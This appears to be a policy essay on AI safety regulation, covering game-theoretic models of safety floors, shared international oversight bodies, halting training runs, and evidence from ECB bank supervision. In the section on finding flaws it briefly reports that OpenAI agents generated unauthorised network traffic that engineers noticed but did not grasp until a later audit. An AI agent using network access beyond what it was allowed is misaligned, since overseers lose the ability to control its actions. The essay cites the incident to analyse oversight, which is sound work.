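Many frontier developers sell access to their models to companies that build applications, such as software for summarising doctors' notes. A safety rule for either the developer or the application company can change how much the other does to improve safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that brings a general-purpose model to some level of safety and an application company that can then improve it. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. A regulator can set a minimum safety level, or floor,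 for either company or both.

In the simplest version, each company pays the square of the safety it adds, and revenue equals the final safety level. If the companies share revenue equally, the outcomes are:

| Rule | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Application company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Final product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
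| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, final product 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without regulation, the companies achieve a safety level of 0.50. A rule then requires the final product to reach 0.49, but binds only the application company. The developer knows that the application company will have to reach 0.49 even if the developer does nothing. Reaching that level alone costs the application company 0.240 and brings in 0.245, so complying is just worthwhile. The developer therefore stops investing and earns more, and the product ends up slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

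The drop can be larger. With a floor of 0.38 and an equal revenue split, the developer still prefers not to invest, and final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.38. If the companies can renegotiate after the regulator announces this floor, they could avoid the drop by cutting the developer's share of revenue to just under 48%, which would make the developer prefer to invest. With a floor of 0.49, the drop is much harder to avoid this way, because the developer would have to accept less than 4% of the revenue.

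Laufer and colleagues prove that with costs of this kind, as long as both companies get part of the revenue, there is always some safety floor below the unregulated level that backfires when imposed on the application company. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Laufer compares such a rule to requiring restaurants to inspect every ingredient but placing no duties on their suppliers. The suppliers may relax their own quality controls because they know someone else will check.

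Suitable floors on both companies can make the product safer and leave both companies better off. In the last row of the table, final safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third. An unenforced promise could not achieve this. Once the developer had reached 0.5, the application company would earn 0.313 by adding only 0.25, but only 0.250 by adding the 0.5 it had promised. The developer can foresee this, so it would invest less. The rule acts as a commitment device, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

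The same pattern appears when companies also choose how well the product performs. Laufer and colleagues solved nearly 50,000 versions of that game with different floors and revenue shares. Rules backfired when they were set just below the safety level reached without regulation and applied mainly to the application company. Both companies gained when the rules were about equally strict for both.

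This is a reason to give a shared oversight body authority over frontier developers, instead of leaving safety to the hospitals, banks and software firms that use their models. In the example, a safety floor that applies only to the developer raises safety but lowers the developer's profit from 0.188 to 0.125, while the application company benefits. Developers therefore have a reason to accept strict rules only if their customers also face rules.

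The model assumes that the regulator can measure safety exactly and punish any shortfall. This is a generous assumption for frontier AI, and a minimum safety level that only appears to bind would not reassure either company about the other's effort. The backfiring result may also depend on how the model represents the market. Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) studies one developer that supplies several competing companies. In his model, minimum safety levels increase safety investment whether they apply to the developer or to its customers, and weak rules do not backfire. He attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using a simple cost function and not modelling competition and bargaining directly.

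Tsoy also finds that, without regulation, the developer may invest too little in safety. It chooses its investment before negotiating fees with its customers, so they can keep part of the benefit, much as in the hold-up problem. Strict rules raise safety but reduce the developer's profits and may drive it out of the market. His model covers frequent, lower-impact errors such as toxic answers or bad legal advice, not catastrophic risks. Together the two papers show that a weak rule for application companies can backfire under plausible conditions, but not that it usually will.

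### When developers should do less

Some crowding out is efficient. In the usual economic sense, which Trout also uses, a developer takes the right amount of care when a little more would cost as much as it is worth to society. If an inspector catches half of all flaws, extra work by the developer prevents fewer accidents than it would without the inspector, so the right amount of work is smaller.

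The two-developer model can separate this sensible reduction from underinvestment. Without a body, effort is 0.20 and the best level for the two developers jointly is 0.40. Under the lenient body that finds half of all flaws, effort falls to 0.125, but the best joint level also falls, to 0.225. The shortfall halves, from 0.20 to 0.10, even though developers do less. The 0.225 figure assumes that the 10% of revenue a developer loses after a flaw is a real cost, such as a delay, rather than a fine that somebody else receives.

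A common body can also save money by avoiding duplication. If six developers each pay $5 million to build much the same test for biological weapons risk, and the body can build one for all of them for $8 million, the developers' combined spending falls by $30 million and safety need not suffer. *A taxonomy of public provision* makes the more general point that when a government provides a public good, or a private good that also affects other people, it provides enough to crowd out private provision completely. On that view, private spending may disappear simply because the government has taken over a job that suits it.

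A cut in a developer's safety budget does not always mean that oversight has failed, but it is more worrying where the developer has knowledge that the oversight body cannot easily replace. A company that closes its safety team loses people who know its systems well, and it may not be able to rebuild the team quickly if governments later cut the body's funding. Developers who rely on inspectors to find new dangers may also become less inclined to look for dangers on their own.

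The reply is weakest for catastrophes. Suppose an undetected flaw also does 20 units of harm to the public, four times what a release earns. With the lenient body's terms and the other numbers from the first table, the best level of effort on any system developers build is then the maximum, 1, unless the body detects more than about 60% of flaws. If the harm is 200 units, the best level stays at 1 unless the body detects more than about 95%.

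## Can a shared body replace enforceable commitments?

Governments and developers want promises about safety spending because they want fewer dangerous systems to reach the public. A shared oversight body could pursue that aim directly. If it covered every developer able to build a dangerous system, found enough of the flaws in their systems, and was able and willing to stop flawed ones, few dangerous systems would reach the public, however much each developer spent. Nobody would have to define safety research or prove how hard a red team had searched. Developers could use any cheap way they found to build safe systems, but they couldn't release their systems if they neglected safety.

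In the two-developer model from the previous section, the body would not have to be an especially good inspector to replace a binding commitment. With c = 10, L = 2 and V = 5, a binding commitment by both developers leaves each system with a 0.60 risk of reaching the public with a flaw. The table shows the share of flaws the body would have to find to do equally well without a commitment. The second row uses a stricter commitment, of the kind a government might impose, that holds effort at 0.80.

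| Commitment to match | Risk per system | Detection rate needed if r = 0 | Detection rate needed if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' joint commitment (effort 0.40) | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Stricter public standard (effort 0.80) | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The rates in the first row are low partly because the developers' own commitment is easy to match. Developers set it without considering harm to the public, so it leaves most systems flawed. To match a commitment that did protect the public, the body would have to find at least two thirds of all flaws.

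Developers also do less safety work under a body that matches the joint commitment. Their effort is about 0.26 under the strict body and 0.16 under the lenient one, compared with 0.40 under the commitment.

### Covering every developer that matters

These results assume that the body covers both developers. If it finds half of all flaws but covers only one developer, the other still has a 0.80 chance of releasing a flawed system. The expected number of flawed systems reaching the public is then 1.125 if r = 0 and 1.24 if r = 0.9, compared with 0.65 and 0.875 if both developers are covered. Under a commitment by both developers it is 1.20, so covering only one developer is at best slightly better than the commitment and can be worse.

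There are good theoretical reasons to doubt that every country would join. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied agreements that no higher authority can enforce, so a country stays in only if leaving would make it worse off. He found that many countries will join such an agreement only when cooperation gains them little over acting alone.

In a simple example of this kind, ten identical countries each choose how many units of precaution to require of their developers. Every unit is worth $1 billion to each of the ten countries, and requiring x units costs a country x²/2 billion dollars. A country acting alone chooses one unit. Members of an agreement also count the benefit to each other, so in a group of four, each requires four units at a cost of $8 billion. A member that left would go back to one unit and save $7.5 billion. It would lose $3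 billion from its own weaker precautions and another $3 billion because the three remaining members would each cut back by one unit. It would still gain $1.5 billion by leaving, so a group of four is not stable. In a group of three, a member would gain nothing by leaving, so the group can last, but it raises the total only from 10 units to 16, while all ten countries acting together would require 100.

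Trade could hold a larger group together. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Each country would license and supervise its own developers, and the organisation would check that the country's rules met common standards. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries to be certified. In the ten-country example, a member of a complete agreement would gain $31.5 billion by leaving, so it would stay if losing access to the other members' markets cost it more than that. Scholefield and colleagues also cite research finding that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include a means of enforcement.

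The strength of the threat of exclusion depends on which countries have already joined. If the United States and China were members, exclusion would seriously harm almost any other country. If neither had joined, excluding them would mostly deprive the members of the best AI products.

Frontier AI also has fewer producers than pollution does. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies, all in the United States or allied countries. He proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which those countries would export large quantities of the best chips only to states that met international safety standards. A handful of governments could start it, and others would then have a strong reason to comply. But Belfield thinks the agency setting the standards would probably consist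 of US allies and exclude China, because of general antagonism, Chinese objections to existing chip controls and fears of espionage. That would leave one of the two leading countries outside, like the half-covered industry in the model. Denying China chips also gives it more reason to make its own, and the more it succeeded, the weaker the threat of withholding them would become.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies extreme risks from AI, make a much more restrictive proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company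 might catch up in around six months. An agreement that covered only the two countries would probably last a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up. If these rough estimates are right, the two governments could begin on their own but would soon need nearly every other country to join.

Someone also has to decide which developers the rules cover. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set the threshold for international rules anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Any fixed threshold also becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls each year to about a third of what it was. At that rate, a system that needs ten times the permitted amount today would fit under the limit in about two years. Scher and colleagues would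 therefore also restrict research into better training methods, which means watching thousands or tens of thousands of researchers as well as a few companies. Full coverage of today's frontier developers therefore seems achievable if both leading governments want it, but increasingly difficult to maintain.

### Finding the training runs and finding the flaws

Inspectors have to know that a system exists before they can look for its flaws. Governments can already do a fair amount to locate large training runs, because these need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs records and financial intelligence as the most feasible methods, followed by remote sensing, such as satellite images of data centres. On-site inspections are harder to arrange, and monitoring devices built into the chips are the least feasible because they still need research and might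 require replacing or modifying existing hardware.

Establishing what the chips are doing is harder. According to Scher and colleagues, inspectors using current technology would probably need continuing physical access to them. Remote methods are at an early stage, and an owner whose chips haven't been located could defeat some of them by not installing the necessary software. The proposed agreement would therefore ban anyone from keeping more computing power outside monitored sites than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running nonstop at their rated 16-bit speed, they would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit above which the agreement would prohibit training.

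Even perfect knowledge of every training run would not reveal which systems were dangerous. The body would also need evaluations, and Scholefield and colleagues report that nobody yet knows how to make these valid, reliable and comprehensive. Small changes in a test's wording can change the result a lot. They quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify that a system is safe.

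Luca Righetti argues that tests of dangerous capabilities can clear weak models but leave an inspector unsure about strong ones. A model that cannot answer hard questions about biology probably can't help anyone build a biological weapon, but a model that answers them well might be able to help, or might only be good at exam questions. The strong models are the ones the shared body would have to decide about. Righetti suggests tests that would persuade policymakers to act, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts with access to the model could make a weapon. Such a trial would give much better evidence, but it would take time and need strict safeguards of its own.

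National secrecy could reduce the detection rate further. The most thorough evaluations require access to a model's internal workings, and public institutes may be able to run them only on models from their own country. Members of a shared body would then have to accept each other's results, so a Chinese official would rely on an American institute's assessment of an American model, and vice versa.

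The incident at OpenAI shows how much people can miss even with full access. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's engineers saw some of its agents' unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An outside inspector arriving in June would have had less information than those engineers.

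A defender of the substitution argument can reply that the body needs to find only 19% or 29% of flaws to match the developers' commitment. This is a good reply for ordinary flaws, because inspectors who use different methods from the developer might well find one in five of those it missed, although nobody has measured the rate for frontier systems. But the body would have to find a much larger share of catastrophic flaws, so the reply is weak for those. Existing tests may also be worst at finding them, since nobody can anticipate every way a new system might cause harm.

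The body could rely less on finding flaws itself by making the developer prove that the system is safe. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, public institutes would have to be convinced that a model posed no unacceptable risk. They could then block the release of a flawed system without finding the flaw, if the developer's evidence was too weak to rule it out. The rule would also block some harmless systems, and more of them if the institutes were hard to convince.

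Scher and colleagues go further and argue that governments should set a low limit on the scale of training without waiting for evidence of danger, because nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities. Inspectors would then count chips and operations, which they can do much better than they can find flaws. However, the limit would stop safe systems as well as dangerous ones. It would have prohibited the training of some existing models, including DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

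### Who could stop the work

In the model, finding a flaw helps only if the body can act on it. To match the developers' commitment, a body that finds half of all flaws must therefore stop at least 38% of the flawed systems it identifies if r = 0, or at least 58% if r = 0.9. The main proposals differ in who would stop these systems.

| Proposal | Who judges | What leads to a halt | Who carries it out | Pressure on a country that refuses |
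|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | National regulators, under international standards | Doubt that a training run or release is safe enough | National regulators | No exports of advanced chips |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Public AI safety institutes | Unacceptable risk in a model above a computing threshold | Member governments | Possibly less trade and a smaller share of AI's benefits |
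| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Coalition officials and inspectors | Training above 10²⁴ operations, or an unapproved run above 10²² | Member governments | Diplomacy and sanctions, then other ways of disrupting the work |

Belfield models his International AI Agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would develop standards, check compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI, but leave decisions about particular systems to national regulators. In their abstract, Scholefield and colleagues give safety institutes the authority to pause development. Under their detailed provisions, however, the institutes only determine that a risk is unacceptable, and member governments must ensure that development stops. The MIRI proposal has the broadest prohibition, but it too relies on governments to enforce the rules on their own territory.

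None of these bodies could therefore stop a developer whose government refused to cooperate. In the terms that Aghion and Tirole used for companies, the body would have some formal authority, but the host government would keep most of the real authority. This matters less in Belfield's plan, because losing access to chips would be a severe penalty. Belfield notes that chips become outdated within months or years, so a country could not defy the agency for long and stay at the frontier. But until its chips are outdated, a developer could keep using them, and they may be enough to train and release the system in dispute, which may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

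Technology could give the body more direct control. Belfield describes chips that would slow down or stop working unless their digital certificates were regularly renewed. In another design, a large training run could begin only after several parties had approved it cryptographically, giving each a veto. He suggests these features mainly to prevent smuggling, but they could also let an international body halt a run without waiting for a government to act. Engineers would first have to build the features into new chips at reasonable cost and make them hard to remove. Governments would also have to let foreigners switch off some of their most valuable computers, and they may well refuse.

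Somebody should test the power to stop a system, whatever form it takes. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop that nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". They want organisations to name the person who can stop a system, say when the arrangement took effect, publish how often challenges changed a decision, and either test a stop under independent observation or admit that they haven't. They warn against treating the number of stops as a score, since a challenge that changes a plan early may make a stop unnecessary. A shared body could run a similar test by ordering a short halt to a real training run and timing how long the developer took to comply. This would be expensive, but it would show whether the order reached the people who control the machines.

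### Would the members let it act?

The governments that host the leading developers would probably have the most influence over a shared body, and they would also lose the most from a halt. They would face the same time-inconsistency problem as a central bank, which is tempted to allow inflation after people have signed their wage contracts. Once a company had built a system, these governments would be tempted to allow its release.

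Suppose a training run costs $10 billion, and the finished system would bring its host country $14 billion in benefits and an expected $6 billion in harm. Before the run, the government has good reason to forbid it, because the country would lose $2 billion overall. Once the company has spent the $10 billion, blocking the release would leave the country $8 billion worse off than allowing it. A government could therefore sincerely support a strict rule and still oppose applying it to the finished system. If the system would also do $20 billion of harm abroad, the other members would want to block it, but the host would still gain from the release.

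The real amounts are much larger. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with commitments lasting years. They also observe that governments depend on the companies they regulate for their operations and sometimes for investment or tax revenue. A long halt could endanger all of this, and both the company and its investors would complain to the host government.

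Voting rules can make the problem better or worse. In the full text of the MIRI researchers' draft agreement, an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China governs the coalition. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from inspectors representing each country, which is a strong protection because a lenient host government cannot approve a run alone. But a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a site on suspicion of a violation, needs the consent of the whole Council, so either country could refuse an inspection of its own territory. Council members can also veto decisions of the coalition's technical body, including an order to pause a run already under way.

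The draft lets both countries gather intelligence independently and bans interference with the other's satellites and similar methods, so vetoing an inspection would itself be grounds for suspicion. The suspicious country could then threaten to leave or to resume its own training. But rivals ordinarily bargain this way, and the shared body adds little except information.

A halt may nevertheless be in a host country's own interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that would hurt both. The outcome depends on how bad each state thinks the catastrophe would be, how far ahead one of them is, how much winning is worth and how sure they are that superintelligence is possible.

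In a simplified version, two equally capable states each value a safe win at 1 and a safe loss at 0. Each has a 50% chance of winning if both race or both pause, and a state that races while its rival pauses has a 90% chance. If the harm from a catastrophe is less than about twice the benefit of winning, each state races even when its rival pauses. If the harm is more than about 22 times the benefit, each pauses whatever its rival does. Between these values, each state does what it expects its rival to do.

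As in Fudenberg and Koh's model of companies, outside help matters most in this middle range. A shared body could assure each state that the other has stopped, without forcing either to stop. However, Roussel and colleagues also find that when one state is ahead, it may prefer to pause while the state behind sees a chance to overtake and keeps racing. If both had joined a shared body, one member would then be unwilling to pause.

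The preprint argues that a mutual pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as a grave danger. It cites expert statements and a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This is reasonable evidence of growing public concern but weaker evidence about governments, which may put more weight on military and economic rivalry. The preprint itself says the room for a pause currently appears limited, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

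Governments could reduce the temptation to give way by requiring approval before a company starts an expensive training run. In the $10 billion example, the host has no reason to approve a run it already expects to be harmful. Both Belfield and the MIRI researchers include approval at this stage. Early approval helps less with flaws that nobody could have known about until the system existed, which are the cases where the power to block finished systems matters most.

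Members could also agree in advance on the results that would stop a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to stock exchanges, which suspend trading when prices move by a set amount, so that nobody has to decide during a panic. An automatic rule works well when the trigger is a number everyone can see, like a share price. For AI, officials would often have to decide whether a worrying test result met the agreed definition, and a reluctant government could argue about that for weeks. Of the four conditions for substitution, willingness looks the hardest to meet, at least for the countries whose companies lead.

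### Are joining and obeying promises too?

These difficulties suggest that oversight still depends on prior commitment. A country that joins a shared body promises to admit its inspectors, supply information and stop its own companies when the body objects. It makes these promises before it knows which systems will be in dispute, and it will sometimes want to break them. The body helps only if governments can enforce these promises against each other, and a critic may ask why, in that case, they could not enforce promises about safety directly.

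The critic is right that commitment is still necessary, but delegation to a shared body replaces a promise that others cannot verify with several that they usually can, such as promises to admit inspectors and to obey an order to stop. This is the best reason to think that such a body could succeed where a spending pledge would fail. There is also some precedent for rivals accepting intrusive checks, since Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's inspectors to their missile sites under a 1987 agreement.

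As with a fine, the expected penalty for breaking such a promise has to outweigh the gain. A host country may doubt that the other members would impose a chip embargo. They might well hesitate, because they would lose sales and could face retaliation.

The penalties would also affect some countries more than others. A threat to withhold advanced chips can put pressure on a country that imports them, but it puts little on the United States, which designs many of them and leads the existing export controls. Its allies make essential equipment and could in principle withhold it, though it is hard to imagine them doing so over the release of one AI system. The United States, which has the largest concentration of frontier developers, would therefore be among the hardest countries to hold to its commitments. Its compliance would depend mostly on its own laws and voters, and on whether its government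 believed that China was complying too.

### Using a body and commitments together

A middle view is that a shared body and enforceable commitments work better together. The model partly supports this. Suppose the body finds half of all flaws and lets developers keep 90% of their revenue. Without a commitment, the risk per system is about 0.44. If a commitment also kept both developers' effort at 0.40, the risk would fall to 0.30, half the risk with the commitment alone.

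Nobody could enforce that promise exactly, but a looser one would still help. Effort under this lenient body falls to 0.125, below the 0.20 that developers would choose without one. If they promised only to keep effort at 0.20 or above, the risk would be 0.40. An auditor might be able to enforce such a minimum, since it is easier to notice that a company has closed its safety team than to judge whether the team is working hard enough.

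The most useful commitments to have alongside a shared body are probably those that make its inspections more effective. Developers could promise to register their tests in advance, preserve their logs, protect employees who report problems and give inspectors the same access as their own staff. Inspectors can check most of these measures, which would raise the detection rate and make flaws harder to hide under a strict body, when developers have the most reason to hide them. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty similarly combines evaluations of models with audits of a developer's security, risk management and safety culture. Scholefield and colleagues think governments could introduce the security and governance audits soon because other dangerous industries already have them.

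A shared body can also make commitments more credible. Its inspectors could collect the evidence that a court or arbiter would need. They could also judge whether a developer had kept a vague promise, such as one to test a system thoroughly, by comparing its work with what they know of other developers' work. The European Commission already combines oversight with enforceable commitments, since it can make a developer's own offer binding.

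Neither a shared body nor enforceable commitments must be complete before work on the other begins. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older mechanisms of control, from referees to second signatures, and found that nearly all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. They propose that a laboratory start by publishing who can stop its systems and how long its checks take. A contract giving an outsider the power to stop a system would come later, followed by a law. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest reaching their agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. A gradual start is much more likely than a complete treaty. Its main danger is that governments and companies will stop at the early steps, which require little of them, and treat published procedures and voluntary inspections as if they already gave an outsider the power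 to halt a dangerous system.

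## Evidence from European bank supervision

Euro-area governments have given a common authority the job of inspecting an industry whose failures cross borders. Until November 2014, national authorities supervised every bank in the euro area. The European Central Bank (ECB) then took over the most important banks under the Single Supervisory Mechanism, and national authorities kept the rest. Researchers can therefore compare the two groups before and after the change.

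The ECB has all three powers of a full shared oversight body. It can inspect banks on site, require them to hold more capital, impose sanctions and withdraw their licences (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2019, *Banking supervision, monetary policy and risk-taking*). It directly supervises any bank with more than €30 billion in assets and some smaller ones, such as the three largest in each country. In total, it supervises more than 110 banks, which together hold about 82% of euro-area banking assets (Raunig and Sigmund, *Restoring Confidence in Systemically Important Banks*).

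Banks invest in safety by holding capital (owners' money that absorbs losses), turning away risky borrowers, and working to measure risk accurately. A bank that holds more capital because a supervisor ordered it to is only complying, so changes in lending and risk measurement are better evidence of whether supervision crowds in or crowds out banks' own safety efforts.

The comparison has two limits. The banks were not chosen at random, and large banks differ from small ones in many ways. Every bank also already had a supervisor, so the studies measure the effect of moving oversight from a national authority to a shared one. They can't show what happens when oversight is introduced where there was little before, which is closer to the situation of frontier AI in most countries.

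### A stricter view of the same loans

Large banks usually calculate their required capital with their own statistical models, which supervisors approve and check. The models estimate each borrower's probability of default. That estimate largely determines the loan's risk weight, the share of the loan counted in calculating required capital. An optimistic estimate saves the bank money, much as an optimistic safety test would save an AI developer time.

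*Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) uses data from 2008 to 2017 on 43 German banks that use such models. The ECB took over supervision of 29 of them, and German supervisors kept the other 14. Average risk weights rose by 5.7 percentage points at the banks that moved and fell by 1.2 points at the banks that stayed, a difference of 6.9 points. The two groups might have had different customers, so the researchers also compared loans to the same firm from banks in both groups, and found a difference of 7.1 points.

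If a €100 million loan has a risk weight of 47%, about the average for these banks, and the capital requirement is 10%, the bank needs €4.7 million of capital for the loan. Adding 7.1 percentage points to the risk weight raises that to about €5.4 million. Losses on the loans did not change noticeably, so the ECB seems to have taken a stricter view of the same risks.

German supervisors had apparently been lenient with big banks. Before the ECB took over, large banks gave the same firm a risk weight 8.2 points lower than small banks did, even though their losses on such loans were 0.6 percentage points higher. Under the ECB, both gaps disappeared. The closing of the gap in losses is hard to reconcile with the finding that losses didn't change, and Haselmann and colleagues do not fully explain it.

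The make-up of inspection teams offers partial evidence that large banks' greater caution after the financial crisis depended on who supervised them. Each bank under the ECB has a joint team of ECB and national staff, and the team's leader cannot come from the bank's home country. A bank with subsidiaries in other euro-area countries gets more foreign inspectors. Among German banks of similar size and complexity, risk weights rose by about 2.2 points more where the team had a smaller share of local staff. But that share differed by only about 3%, so other differences between the banks may have contributed.

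### Why the common supervisor was stricter

Haselmann and colleagues suspect that big banks had influence over their national supervisors, for example because the banks could offer supervisors jobs later. The researchers found no sign that supervisors favoured troubled banks, as they would have done if they had mainly wanted to protect the local economy.

Altavilla and colleagues reach a different conclusion from a much larger dataset. They combined the official credit registers of 15 European countries, with more than 280 million observations from 2012 to 2017, but left several countries out of the main analysis because of data problems. The ECB's effect was especially strong at banks with more than €300 billion in assets. It was no stronger at the largest bank in each country, which in a small country may be a modest bank with a lot of local influence. They therefore doubt that local influence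 explains the leniency. They think the ECB is stricter with giant banks because it considers the harm their failure would do in other countries.

Germany's most influential banks are also very large in absolute terms, so the two explanations are hard to separate by studying Germany alone. The difference matters for AI. If the ECB is stricter because it counts harm abroad, any regulator with an international mandate should tend to be stricter than a national one. If it is stricter because its inspectors are more distant from the banks, a shared AI body that let American staff inspect American developers and Chinese staff inspect Chinese ones would lose much of the benefit.

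Supervisors' skill and resources may also matter. *Supranational Banking Supervision, Credit Supply and Risk-Taking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the multi-country study, lists supervisors' ability as one of the mechanisms. It measures ability by supervisors' qualifications, hours of training and number relative to the number of banks. The 2019 paper also found that the ECB reduced risk-taking most in countries whose public institutions were already weak. If the same pattern holds for AI, a shared body would add most where national oversight is poor, and less in a country that already has a good AI institute.

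### Banks became more careful borrowers' judges

The strongest evidence of crowding in comes from banks' choice of borrowers. Altavilla and colleagues measured a firm's riskiness by the share of its debt on which payments were more than 90 days late. When the ECB took over supervision of a bank, the bank cut its lending to firms that were one standard deviation riskier on this measure. The cut was about 8% in countries hit hard by the debt crisis and about 5% elsewhere. Lending to firms with no late payments rose by 11% to 15%, so the banks appear to have chosen their borrowers better rather than just lending less.

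The result held when the researchers compared only the three smallest banks the ECB supervised in each country with the three largest it did not. It was absent in the Czech Republic and Romania, where supervision did not change because they are in the EU but not in the euro area. Three of the paper's four authors worked at the ECB, the supervisor they were assessing, so agreement from other researchers is valuable. Avignone, Altunbas, Polizzi and Reghezza (2021) provide some in *Centralised or decentralised banking supervision?*. They followed 746 European banks from 2011 to 2018 and found that banks under the ECB reduced their credit risk compared with banks under national supervisors.

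*The Single Supervisory Mechanism, Loan Growth vs. Volatility, and Granular Risk Spillovers* (Baum, Ludolph and Tonzer, 2026) provides the most recent evidence and covers a longer period, with data on 3,804 banks in 18 countries from 2010 to 2021. One of its measures, the z-score, shows roughly how far a bank's profits would have to fall, relative to their usual swings, to wipe out its capital. ECB supervision was associated with z-scores about 54% higher and fluctuations in loan growth about 17% smaller. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the ECB had taken over other large banks, they found no such pattern. Still, they call their results descriptive because the ECB does not supervise a random set of banks.

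Baum and colleagues found no statistically significant fall in the share of bad loans, which seems to conflict with the other two studies. One possible reason is that bad loans stay on a bank's books for years, so the total changes slowly even if new lending becomes safer. The studies also cover different banks and periods.

Crowding in is roughly what the two-developer model would predict here, because a bank that understates its risks may well be worse off if the supervisor notices than if nobody does. Once caught, it has to find more capital, whereas taxpayers may bear part of the loss if the problem goes unnoticed.

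Supervision may also reward careful banks. Raunig and Sigmund, who work at Austria's central bank, compared euro-area banks from 2005 to 2019 and found that ECB supervision raised returns on assets, even though it increased operating costs. They attribute this mainly to greater confidence in the banks and to better risk management. A sound bank gains more when people believe it is sound, and approval from a respected inspector helps convince them. The same could apply to an AI developer whose customers cannot judge safety for themselves.

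### Preparing for the inspection

Some of the caution began before the ECB took over. European leaders agreed on the common supervisor in June 2012, and by 2013 banks could work out whether it would cover them. Baum and colleagues report that Fiordelisi, Ricci and Stentella Lopes (2017) found that banks due to come under ECB supervision cut lending more than other banks, to shrink their balance sheets and raise their capital ratios.

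A bank can look safer by cutting its loans, without adding any capital. A bank with €8 billion of capital and €100 billion of loans has a capital ratio of 8%. If it cuts its loans to €90 billion, the ratio rises to 8.9%. The bank is a little safer, since the same capital covers fewer loans, but it may turn away healthy borrowers.

Altavilla and colleagues found that banks in the countries hit hard by the debt crisis changed their lending to risky firms when the ECB took over supervision in 2014, not when they learned that it would. This and the earlier finding could both be true, because banks may have reduced lending in general to prepare for the takeover and become choosier about borrowers only once the new inspectors were looking at individual loans.

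Some of the preparation seems to have been temporary. Before taking over supervision, the ECB reviewed the quality of banks' assets. *Stressed Banks*, by Abbassi, Iyer and colleagues, found that banks facing the review reduced their riskier securities and their lending after the announcement, then bought riskier securities again once they had complied. If AI oversight relied on one test before release, a developer could similarly make a serious effort for the test and relax afterwards. Baum and colleagues' results suggest that continuing supervision has more lasting effects, though they measured banks' overall stability, not their securities trading.

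### What a distant supervisor doesn't know

A central supervisor often depends on local ones for information. *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* (Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2021) models a central authority that makes every decision about banks but relies on local supervisors to investigate them. In the model, local supervisors have less reason to investigate when the central authority is stricter than they would like, because their findings may lead to decisions they oppose.

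Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of being very weak and a 20% chance of being slightly weak, and only an inspection can reveal its condition. The local supervisor values closing a very weak bank at 10, but counts closing a slightly weak one as a loss of 6 because of the jobs involved. An inspection costs it 1. If the local supervisor decides on closure, it closes only a very weak bank, so the inspection has an expected benefit of 2, which exceeds its cost. If the central authority would close the bank in either case, the expected benefit falls to 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, and the local supervisor doesn't inspect. If nobody acts without an inspection, the stricter central authority then closes no banks.

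In Carletti and colleagues' model, banks may then take more risk than they did under local supervision. But the central authority's higher standards reduce risk-taking, so the overall effect depends on which influence is stronger. The ECB only partly resembles the model's central authority, because its own staff join the inspections. It has formal authority over the banks, but national supervisors, who know the banks better, keep some of the real authority.

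Haselmann and colleagues found signs of lost information in Germany. They tested how well each bank's model ranked borrowers by risk, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Banks | Accuracy before the change | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Larger banks that moved to the ECB | 0.634 | 0.614 |
| Banks that stayed with German supervisors | 0.518 | 0.585 |

The larger banks' models became slightly worse and the other banks' models improved, but the larger banks' models were still more accurate at the end. Their estimates also became more alike, as the spread of default probabilities fell by 6% compared with banks under national supervision, mostly among safer borrowers.

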